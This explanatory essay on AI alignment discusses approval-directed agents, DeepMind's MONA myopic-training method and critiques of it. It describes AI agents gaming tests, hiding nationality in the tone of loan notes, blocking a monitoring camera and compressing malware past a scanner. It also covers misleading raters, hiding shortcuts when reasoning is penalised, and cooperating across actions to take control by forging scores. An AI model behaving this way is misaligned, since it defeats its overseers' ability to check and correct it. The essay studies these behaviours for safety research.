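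Training a chatbot on single replies comes fairly close to meeting two of the conditions. If we treat a whole reply as one action, an episode contains only that action, and an ordinary chatbot has little chance to alter its scores. The rater is more of a problem, because a reward model's quick score may be far from anyone's considered opinion. Training an agent on long programming tasks also breaks the condition about single actions. Redwood Research points out that when such a task gets only one score at the end, every action gets credit for the whole result, so even a model that cares only about its current action behaves like an episode seeker.

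Agents that make the same choices under these conditions still have different aims, and they would choose differently if the protection on the score record failed.

### What to call a model that wants approval

Researchers also disagree about how to classify a model whose goal is human approval. Hubinger describes some models as having a "pointer" to what their trainers want. In his analogy, Jesus Christ directly values what God values, while Martin Luther has only a pointer to God's values because he values whatever the Bible tells him to do.

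Carlsmith doesn't find the distinction clear. A model that values gold coins must have some concept of gold coins, so arguably it also points at something in its picture of the world. In a comment on a draft of *Scheming AIs*, Hubinger replied that he expects nearly all goals to work like pointers, and that he includes the direct kind mainly for teaching.

Carlsmith's more important objection was that Hubinger's categories left no obvious place for reward-on-the-episode seekers. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, then under Hubinger's categories, the model could value the coins directly, value them through a pointer, or play along for the sake of some longer-term goal, but it could not value the reward itself. Hubinger answered that he cares most about training on human approval. He said the most plausible reward maximiser such training might produce is a model that values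 human approval through a pointer, and that his comparison with schemers therefore already covers reward seekers.

Carlsmith was wary of saying that developers reward human approval. He thought it more natural to say that they reward what people approve of, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. On this view, honesty in a chatbot corresponds to gold coins in the simpler example, and approval is part of the system that checks for honesty.

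Their disagreement affects what we should call an approval-directed agent, but not what the agent does. If developers are rewarding approval itself, an agent that wants approval is what Carlsmith calls a training saint. If they are rewarding honesty and using approval only to measure it, the same agent is closer to a reward seeker. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could identify a single correct "specified goal".

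Hubinger's phrase "human approval" also covers both the recorded rating and the considered one. In the coding example, a model alters the record if it aims for the recorded rating, but not if it aims for considered approval. Carlsmith's category includes both, since he allows for reward seekers with platonic targets. An approval-directed agent could therefore count as an unusual reward seeker that goes by a hypothetical rating and looks at only one action at a time.

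It would not fully fit his description, however, because he assumes that reward seekers understand their situation. He sets aside models that don't, and gives the deliberately silly example of one that values something like reward but thinks it is a giraffe. Arthur needs to know a great deal about Hugh's judgement, but it could act on that judgement without knowing that anyone had trained it.

Carlsmith's alternative, a model that wants the things people approve of, differs from both agents. In the example, if it wanted to write good tests and report on them honestly, it would write thorough tests, have no reason to alter the record, and reject the misleading summary even if the most careful overseer would rate it higher.

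## Does judging one action at a time remove the motive to take control?

In the invented coding example, the reward-on-the-episode seeker wrote trivial tests because they made it easier to score well on its next step. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a real language model almost the same task, and it learned to do the same. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method meant to prevent this. MONA credits each action only with its own score, and they describe its aim as similar to that of Christiano's approval-directed agents.

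A plan to take control nearly always has early steps whose benefits come only later. If training never credits a model with later benefits, it shouldn't teach the model to take those steps.

### How MONA scores an action

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. A model does this when it earns a high total reward through a strategy that its developers wouldn't want and that needs at least two steps to work. For example, trivial tests earn little by themselves, and a program that does almost nothing fails proper tests, but the two together earn full marks.

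At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the score for the present action, the other terms are the scores for later actions, and γ is the discount factor. Purely myopic training keeps only rᵢ. By itself that would produce an agent with little reason to prepare for anything, so MONA adds a forecast to the score and favours the action with the highest value of

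rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. MONA's overseer supplies training scores, so it is also a rater.

Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests are both correct, and both earn an immediate reward of 3. The overseer expects thorough tests to be more useful, and so adds 5 for them and 3 for trivial ones. The totals are 8 and 6, as in the earlier example. In that example, the program then scored 6 after thorough tests and 10 after trivial ones. Ordinary training adds these later scores to the totals, giving 14 for thorough tests and 16 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA leaves the later scores out, so it favours thorough tests.

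The overseer can produce the approval by writing a rule, scoring actions by hand, training a reward model, asking another AI system, or commissioning weeks of research into whether one action was wise. The agent can explain its action before she scores it, though this gives it more room to mislead her. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. If the overseer waited to see whether the program passed its tests and then credited the tests with the result, trivial tests would again score higher. The procedure Ngo calls semi-myopia breaks this requirement because the rater sees the whole run before scoring each action.

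Some current training also makes the reward for individual steps depend on the final outcome. In *AREX* (2026), a research agent earns a bonus for key steps in a long search, but only if the search ends in a valid result. That is reasonable when developers can check the result reliably. If the agent can fool the final check, the bonus also rewards the steps that help to fool it.

### Which motives the theorem removes

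Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's motives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to whatever it affects. An agent has a motive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a score it is trying to maximise.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present situation, each situation affects the next, and each situation affects the score the agent gets in it. The present action therefore affects every later situation and score, and the agent has a motive to control all of them. Under MONA, only the present score counts. By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, a MONA agent therefore has a motive to control its present situation, its immediate reward and its approval, but no later situation or reward.

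A MONA agent gains nothing by stealing a password today to alter tomorrow's scores. It still has a motive to mislead the overseer about its current action, or to alter its current score if a single action is enough.

The theorem applies to an agent that maximises exactly the score MONA gives it. A trained model may pursue a different goal, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only stops training from encouraging multi-step cheating.

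### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each main comparison, both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier actions.

In the coding experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem in ordinary English and first wrote ten tests for it. A separate copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so under ordinary training the model could gain a lot of reward by writing tests that were easy to pass.

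The researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs were worse and did badly on a hidden set of good tests.

The change happened gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote decent programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When it had to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function.

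Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They think this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways. It doesn't seem to explain the cheating, because ordinary training led to cheating without it too. But without the instruction, MONA taught the model nothing new.

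The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. The same Gemini model read an invented loan application, wrote notes that were supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from its notes alone. Another copy of Gemini read the notes and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's income and expenses pointed to the rewarded answer 70 per cent of the time.

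A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only income and expenses could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Across five runs, MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored well above that, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet both kinds of agent received almost no penalties. Swapping the nationalities alone sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but not the MONA agents'.

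The ordinary agents had hidden signals of nationality in the tone of their notes. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agents noted a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when she was English, they stressed how little she had left over and recommended checking her employment history. A person reading only one set of notes would have little reason to object.

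The penalty for mentioning nationality did not cause the agent to use the hidden code. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, and it still used the code. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Training can therefore produce concealed reasoning even when open reasoning isn't penalised.

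The third experiment used the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends as soon as the camera sees a box go in. The researchers based approval for each action on how well an ideal agent that pushes in exactly one box could expect to do afterwards. They then varied the number of steps over which training optimized reward. With MONA, which optimizes over one step, the agent pushed in one box without blocking the camera, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera.

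They also repeated the comparison with small neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data they released:

| | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA looks good only because its agents never discover the cheat. They started training from a network that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating away in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. The coding agents also tried cheating strategies during MONA training but didn't adopt them.

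These are good demonstrations of the mechanism, but the researchers designed the settings so that cheating over several steps would earn more reward, and the two settings with language models had only two steps. Ordinary training doesn't always lead to such strategies. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled how much they could afford through the size of their opening bids. But they settled into competitive bidding, just as they did under MONA.

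### When the overseer's forecasts are poor

Real overseers don't know what an ideal agent would do, so the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid world. The larger the errors, the less reliably the one-step agent completed the task. Training with a horizon of a few steps partly made up for this, and even with large errors they found a horizon at which the agent usually succeeded without cheating. When they removed approval altogether, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it cheated less than an agent trained with very inaccurate approval.

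Errors of this kind mostly made the agent less capable. Letting approval depend on results did more damage. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave the agent's notes to a frozen model (one that was no longer learning) and used the quality of that model's decision as the approval for the notes. The frozen model couldn't learn a private code, but the agent learned to write negative notes about English applicants, which led the model to reject them. The agent was cheating again, even though its own later rewards still didn't count.

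Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In their main experiments with language models, the overseer judged how useful an action seemed without seeing what the agent did next, and they expect this will often be the right choice. Asking a prediction market is riskier, because traders may notice the code in the loan notes and forecast a high score without mentioning that the agent is cheating. Simulating what happens after the action is riskier still. If the overseer watches the real outcome and calculates approval from it as ordinary reinforcement learning would, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

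Heath tried replacing the perfect approval in the grid world with something closer to what developers would have. He trained one simple model to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of cheating, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

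As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. His result doesn't show whether learned approval keeps an agent safe or merely incompetent. It also doesn't independently replicate the main finding, because the rates in the table come from the original team's files.

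### Cheating in current systems

In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought the risks were still limited and developers should improve their monitoring first. Cheating has since become a familiar problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI agents often write the expected answers to tests into their code, exploit the tests themselves, and reason openly about fooling the grader.

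MONA would help with only some of this. An agent can write the expected answers into a program in a single action, and Farquhar and colleagues note that this was possible in their own coding task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on either single replies or whole conversations with simulated users, and the model exploited the reward model in both cases. Some tricks appeared in both, such as asking several questions at once. These tricks pay off within one reply, so ignoring later rewards doesn't discourage them.

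The strongest argument for MONA concerns future agents that cheat in ways developers can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent whose task is to make money using a computer. It discovers that it can send people ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers use ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria that resist it. A MONA agent gets no credit for the money it would make later, and compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer, so training doesn't teach the agent to compress it, even if the overseer never thought of compression.

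### How much ability the method gives up

The rule that stops an agent from learning bad plans the overseer can't follow also stops it from learning good ones. An example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent that earned points only for moves that looked good at the time would have had little chance of learning it.

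Steven Byrnes accepts that never passing credit back through real-world consequences removes the direct encouragement to seek power. But he thinks this drawback is prohibitive, because an agent trained this way may not get anything significant done. He wrote *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* about an earlier form of the idea, which he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, and added MONA to the title in 2025.

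Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who, whenever she writes an email, is certain that the world will end just before she presses Send. Her boss will then inspect the email and send her to heaven or hell according to how good it looks for the project. When the world doesn't end, she believes the same thing about the next email. Real employees may be lazy or dishonest, but they know they will see their boss next week. This employee doesn't care whether her emails work, so her boss's opinion of each one has to provide all the direction.

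Byrnes then describes an agent that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask how hot its factory gets the steel during tempering. This may be an excellent question, but only someone who knows the project in detail could tell. Since the agent isn't trying to build an aeroplane, the overseer must not only see that the question is sensible but also score it above a thousand or a million similar ones that would achieve nothing. He thinks she might have to repeat much of the project to do that.

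Such an agent would find it especially hard to learn what it needs to know. Suppose it proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. It may already know the answer and have found that overseers like such proposals. The overseer can check whether she is unsure herself, but her own uncertainty is a poor guide to what the agent knows. Training would then reward requests for information that look useful to her, whether or not they resolve anything the agent is confused about.

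In reply, Farquhar and colleagues point out that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and they prove that a MONA agent can improve on its teacher. Suppose an expert would make a move that leads to a total of 6. If the overseer scores each move by how well the expert would do afterwards, she may find that a move the expert wouldn't have chosen leads to 8, and the agent will take it. With accurate scores of this kind and perfect training, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. If the overseer instead scores each move by how well a perfect player would do afterwards, the agent plays perfectly, much as Ngo's equivalence result would suggest.

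These proofs show that judging one action at a time doesn't by itself limit an agent to human ability. They don't address Byrnes's objection that no real overseer could supply such accurate scores for an aeroplane.

Another reply is that the overseer can judge each step in light of earlier ones, since MONA allows her to read the record of the project so far, including results. If she approved of a useless test yesterday, she can see today that it found nothing and approve of trying something else. That should prevent some waste, though reading a long record before scoring each step is the sort of burden Byrnes has in mind.

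How much developers lose by using MONA also depends on what it is compared with. In the coding experiment, ordinary training looked better by its own measure but produced worse programs. Some of the reward that developers give up by using MONA is reward for cheating, so they lose nothing of value when it goes. Byrnes himself allows that, with present systems, developers may lose nothing overall or even come out ahead. He expects them to lose a great deal once AI systems can work things out for themselves and learn from their mistakes, though he also worries that his complaints have good answers he hasn't found.

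No experiment has yet measured how much performance is lost by judging one action at a time on a long project in which the agent learns things its overseer doesn't know. Byrnes's objection seems strong for such projects, but weaker for work whose individual steps an informed person can judge.

Developers can choose what counts as one step. Larger steps give the agent more freedom, but also more room to cheat within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. In a version of the grid world where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, they could safely train over a longer time horizon when blocking it took more boxes. In practice, developers won't know how many steps the simplest dangerous plan needs.

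Looking further ahead doesn't always earn more reward. The researchers constructed a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the best short-term choice is also the best long-term one. For the same reason, an agent could carry out a long cheat without planning it, if each step happened to look good. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for cheats, which seems right. But because it could happen, they can't prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of cheating.

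### Models that care about a single action

If a model trained with MONA did come to seek high scores, it might be what Mallen of Redwood Research calls a return-on-the-action seeker, which seeks only a high return on its present action. The return on an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, discounted by γ, and it determines how strongly basic reinforcement learning strengthens the action. Suppose three actions earn rewards of 2, 5 and 1, and γ is 1. Their returns are 8, 6 and 1. By the third step, a return-on-the-action seeker has no reason to protect the 7 points it has already earned.

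When a task gives only one reward, at the end, a return-on-the-action seeker behaves like a reward-on-the-episode seeker, so training favors neither and might produce either. Under MONA the two behave differently, because each action's return is only its own score. A model that gave up 2 points now to gain 4 later would score 2 points lower on the first action, so training would discourage the sacrifice.

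MONA therefore favours return-on-the-action seekers over reward-on-the-episode seekers, but Mallen stresses that it may produce neither. It could instead produce a jumble of habits and drives that together happen to score well, or a model with longer-term desires. Byrnes expects myopic training to strengthen such desires as long as they help the model score well on the next step.

Mallen also suggests a way to avoid much of the loss of ability. Once developers have a return-on-the-action seeker, they could set the approval term at or near zero when they use the model for real work, and tell it that only the final result counts. Each action's return would then be the reward for the whole task, so the model would normally work as hard for that reward as an episode seeker would. But this would give up the protection in Theorem 3.1, because preparing a later cheat would again increase an action's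 return. The remaining hope is that a model that cares only about its present action will find it harder to organise a takeover.

### Whether separate actions would cooperate

A takeover is hard to fit into one action. An agent would have to gain access to computers, avoid detection, and keep control while people tried to stop it, and it would need to see their responses before choosing its next step. Mallen thinks a takeover would be nearly impossible with a single action. How reassuring this is depends on what developers count as an action. One email is unlikely to be enough, but a large program that runs for a week without further choices by the model might do far more. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a safe step may have to be very short for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how short.

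The greater worry is that an agent might take control through several actions combined. Suppose nine actions each weaken some safeguard, and a tenth takes control of the score record. If the agent chooses each action only for that action's own score, then at the tenth it can record a perfect score for that action and has no reason to reward the other nine. If it foresees this when choosing the earlier actions, it has no reason to weaken the safeguards.

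Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town if he pays on arrival. Once the man is in town, paying gains him nothing. A driver who can tell that the man won't pay leaves him there, although both would have been better off with the deal. The nine earlier actions correspond to the driver's choice to give him a ride, and the tenth corresponds to the hitchhiker's choice to pay. In theory, reinforcement learning produces agents that don't pay in such cases, because paying never raises that action's own score.

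But an agent that controls the score record can reward the other nine actions with almost no effort, by filling in nine more numbers. Mallen points out that a slight concern for the other actions, or a general habit of doing small favours, would be enough to make it do so. The same network also produces all ten actions, so if it has such a habit, the agent can expect at each action that the habit will carry over to the others.

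Suppose helping with a plot lowers an action's own score from 8 to 7, but if the plot succeeds, the agent may use its tenth action to raise that score to 10. If the probability of that increase is p, the expected score for helping is 10p + 7(1 − p), which is more than 8 whenever p is above one third. Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that later events can't affect an earlier score, so its diagram has no arrow from one to the other. To keep that assumption true, developers would have to make sure that nobody can change a score afterward, or that changing it has no effect on training.

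Free riding is another obstacle to the plot. If the tenth action gives every action a 10 whether or not it helped, an action that stays out of the plot keeps its 8 if the plot fails and still gets a 10 if it succeeds. The agent therefore has a reason, when choosing each action, to leave the risk to the others, and the plot may never start. The tenth action could give a 10 only to the actions that helped, but the agent might misjudge which ones did.

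Mallen finds these obstacles only slightly reassuring, because small changes in a model's attitudes could remove them. He considers it quite plausible that return-on-the-action seekers would cooperate in a takeover. An approval-directed agent, by contrast, has nothing to gain from the bargain, because forging a score later doesn't change what its overseer would think of the action.

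## What if the overseer can be misled by a single action?

An approval-directed agent has nothing to gain from forging a score, but it can still get a high rating it doesn't deserve. In the worked example about the coding agent, its best move was to write poor tests with a summary that would convince even a careful overseer. Judging one action at a time doesn't prevent this, because writing the tests and the summary is a single action. A reward-on-the-episode seeker will do the same whenever misleading the rater raises its total reward for the episode.

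The problem gets worse as an agent considers more actions. Suppose that one action in a million is worthless but happens to make the overseer rate it 10, and that no good action gets more than 9. An agent that compares a hundred actions has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding a worthless one rated 10, while one that compares ten million is almost certain to. It will then choose that action, even if it has no wish to deceive, because it takes whatever has the highest rating.

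### A simulated overseer with a dial

When Christiano's essay appeared again in 2018, a reader took this objection to its extreme. The reader imagined a computer with unlimited computing power and a perfect scan of Hugh, the overseer. For every action open to Arthur, the approval-directed agent, the computer gives a fresh copy of Hugh a detailed description of the action and a dial to show his approval. Arthur then takes the action with the highest reading. The reader thought this procedure would obviously select a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving.

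Arthur's protection against flattery, which comes from comparing Hugh's ratings in a single mood, doesn't help here. In the thought experiment, each copy of Hugh starts in the same state, but he has to read a description before rating it, and reading it changes his mind.

Christiano replied that Arthur would find such a sequence only if Hugh rated whole sequences. If Arthur has 1,000 possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible plans, and the description of at least one may well overpower Hugh's judgment. If Hugh rates single actions, he sees only 1,000 options at each step, or 100,000 in all. This is a good answer when an action is a chess move or a keystroke, but it is weaker for a language model, whose single action may be a ten-page report, because a report is itself a long sequence of words.

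Christiano also pointed out that the brainwashing happens when Hugh reads the description, so carrying out the action wouldn't have the same bad effect. This is somewhat reassuring when Hugh is a simulation, but if an action gets the highest rating only because of how its description affects Hugh, there is no reason to expect it to be useful or safe. And when real people supply the ratings, reading the descriptions could brainwash them.

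He conceded that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if the process that suggests the actions is unintelligent.

### How easily raters accept bad work

A model can mislead a rater even with limited computing power. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program.

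Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The models learned to pick out or invent evidence to defend wrong answers about the passages. Their programs became harder to read, and some were wrong but passed the tests that people wrote.

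The time limit matters because an approval-directed agent aims for a more considered rating than anyone can give in ten minutes. A longer look would presumably have exposed some of the invented evidence, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

Misleading behaviour can also be hard to see in average ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports experiments in which models learned from the feedback of simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

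Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, but within days it had reconsidered and publicly disagreed with those first favourable reactions.

Other mistakes may take longer to show. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that an idea can be compelling at first and prove useless when somebody tries it. Developers will notice that training on approval is producing such ideas if they fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, the training will look more successful than it is.

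AI systems are also becoming more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The people being persuaded were not overseeing an AI system's work, and persuasion doesn't require deception. Still, the result makes it hard to rely on an unaided person to resist a capable agent's account of its own actions.

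### Strengthening the overseer along with the agent

Christiano's main remedy is to make Hugh smarter than the process that suggests actions. Because Hugh can correct mistakes as they come up, he may only need to be slightly smarter than the agent.

Developers would start with a model less capable than the person overseeing it. They would train the model to give answers the person approves of, then let the person consult it while rating a more capable version. That version would help the person rate the next one, and so on. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification.

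The overseer can still make mistakes, provided they are rare enough that the agent is unlikely to find one. In the invented example, one proposal in a million misled her. If AI help reduced this to one in a trillion, an agent that compared ten million proposals would have only a 0.001 per cent chance of finding a misleading one. Rohin Shah made a similar point when Steven Byrnes objected that AI assistants would never catch everything. Shah said they only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, though he added that this is still quite a high bar.

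An overseer who is smarter than the agent can still be misled if the agent knows something she doesn't. Christiano calls the problem of giving her that knowledge "informed oversight." Suppose an agent is protecting a computer network, and one of its changes stops the alarm from detecting attacks. The overseer sees that the alarm has gone quiet and approves of similar changes in future. If she knew what the agent knows about the alarm, she would see that the change had disabled it.

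Christiano accepts that an overseer can be misled this way even if she never waits for the results of the action she is rating. She may approve of an action because similar ones have turned out well before, and it is hard to judge anything without reasoning that way. Another participant in the discussion replied that a person looking after her own network could make the same mistake. She could, but she would probably try only a few changes, while an agent trained on her approval may try thousands and learn which kinds she likes.

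A stronger overseer also costs more. If a rating costs ten times as much as the action it judges, rating every action makes training eleven times as expensive. Rating one action in a hundred raises the cost by only a tenth, but the agent then has to estimate how the overseer would rate the rest. It may find actions that it expects her to rate too highly, even if she would not. Developers could penalise actions unlike any she has rated, but Byrnes points out that this would also discourage new ideas.

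Hubinger gives further reasons for caution. Hiding a deception may be easier than finding one, so a model could fool a more capable overseer, depending on her tools for looking inside it. Training on approval also directly rewards a model for fooling the person who rates it. The overseer's assistant is an earlier model trained in the same way, so its advice may be persuasive for the same bad reasons as the answer she is checking.

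He mentions a version that avoids much of this. The overseer rates how close the model's answer is to what she would have done without seeing it. A persuasive answer then gains little unless she would have reached it anyway, although she could still misjudge how close it is. However, the model gets no credit for good ideas that she would recognise but never have thought of, and such ideas are a large part of the reason for using approval.

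### Approving each step of thought

Christiano's other remedy is internal approval-direction, which would apply the approval rule to Arthur's reasoning as well as its actions. Without it, Arthur might search for mistakes Hugh is likely to make, because finding them would help it choose a highly rated action.

Arthur could find the misleading summary in the coding example by asking itself which faults Hugh tends to overlook, or by writing ten thousand summaries and picking the one with the highest predicted rating. Hugh would disapprove of looking for his blind spots. He would also disapprove of the huge search if he understood what it was likely to turn up. Arthur might therefore never find the summary, even though Hugh would have rated it 9.

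The reader who proposed the simulated Hugh could not see how this avoids errors instead of moving them one level down. Arthur still chooses its thoughts by predicting Hugh's ratings, and Hugh can misjudge a thought as well as an action. He might approve a decision to open the summary with the tests that passed, and another to keep it to three lines. Both are reasonable, but together they could produce a summary as misleading as one written to deceive him.

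Current models sometimes mislead people without visibly planning to. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their work after reasoning no more suspicious than "Let me summarize what I've done." An overseer who rated that sentence would have no reason to object to it. It is unclear whether the models intend to deceive or are following a habit that has the same effect.

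Christiano also accepts that the approval rule can't govern every operation. A program can't check whether Hugh would approve each time it moves a number within the processor, because checking requires moving numbers. At that level, the agent follows its code or a simple rule of thumb, which somebody chose or the agent learned because it tends to produce approved behaviour. If Hugh's approval was mistaken, the rule of thumb may lead to the same mistake.

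The reader's objection is therefore partly right, but internal approval-direction would reduce errors rather than only move them. In the example with a million proposals, the danger came almost entirely from the size of the search. An agent that never looks for Hugh's mistakes will still run into some, but far fewer than an agent that compares ten million proposals and picks the one he rates highest.

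This benefit depends on an agent that chooses its thoughts by predicted approval, and nobody has shown how to train one. Christiano himself wrote that internal approval was not really relevant to advanced AI built with existing methods. Developers don't choose the individual calculations inside a neural network, and the closest they can easily get is rating the reasoning a model writes down.

### A penalty on written reasoning

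Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading this reasoning has been an effective way to detect misbehaviour, but that it may stop working under different kinds of training.

Google found out by accident what one such kind of training can do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these results:

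| Measure | Result over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Taken with the other two results, the 61 per cent fall does not look like a success. If, as a rough guide, the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the features associated with them, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would become 1,260 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would fall only from 888 to about 801. A person reading the reasoning would miss about four times as many shortcuts as before.

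Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model hid information in its notes even when the penalty was accidentally reversed, rewarding it for being open. A penalty can therefore encourage concealment, but a model may hide information even without one.

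The accident shows that when developers rate the part of a model's thinking they can see, training can change what the model writes and leave its behaviour much the same. It is only a partial test of internal approval-direction, because Christiano wanted approval to determine which calculations the agent performs, while this penalty acted on what the model wrote about them.

Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test did not yet exist. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, Sol, and can do more without writing any. It also quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's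 ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

In July 2025, Pachocki was one of about forty researchers who called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. TNW (2026) reports that they asked developers to consider how readable a model's reasoning is, alongside its abilities, when deciding whether to train or release it. An overseer who wants to judge a model's thoughts may eventually need to examine the activity inside the network instead of reading its written reasoning.

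### Byrnes on rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes believes that a reward can produce an honest agent only if it depends on the agent's thoughts. His *Reward Function Design* calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour or the state of the world. Almost all rewards in AI research are behaviorist, including the scores that language models get from reward models.

Byrnes objects that punishing an agent for lying looks the same, from the outside, as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose a rater catches nine lies in ten. Training then rewards honesty most of the time, but it would always reward a policy of lying only when nobody will notice. He expects a capable agent to learn that policy, and eventually to seize power if it is sure of getting away with it.

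He thinks setting traps for the agent wouldn't change this. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the gate open, and a bus is waiting to take prisoners to a safe country, he will leave. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but they didn't make him want to stay in prison.

Byrnes thinks most people are different because the brain has what he calls approval reward. If someone is paying attention to you and seems pleased, you feel good, and if they seem displeased, you feel bad. Just imagining their reaction produces a much fainter version of the same feeling, so people can take pride in following a rule even when they are alone. They are guided by what their friends would think if the friends could read their minds, because the brain's reward system, unlike the friends, has access to their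 thoughts.

He illustrates this with an all-powerful being that offers him a series of bargains nobody will ever learn about. On the tenth day, he can destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, though no one could punish him for accepting. He thinks an AI system that has repeatedly gained by breaking rules without being seen would have learned to accept.

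A reward of this kind could distinguish honest work from the misleading summary. Hugh sees only the summary, so he rates it 9 however long he thinks about it. A reward that also depended on whether the agent intended to mislead him could be low even if the summary was flawless.

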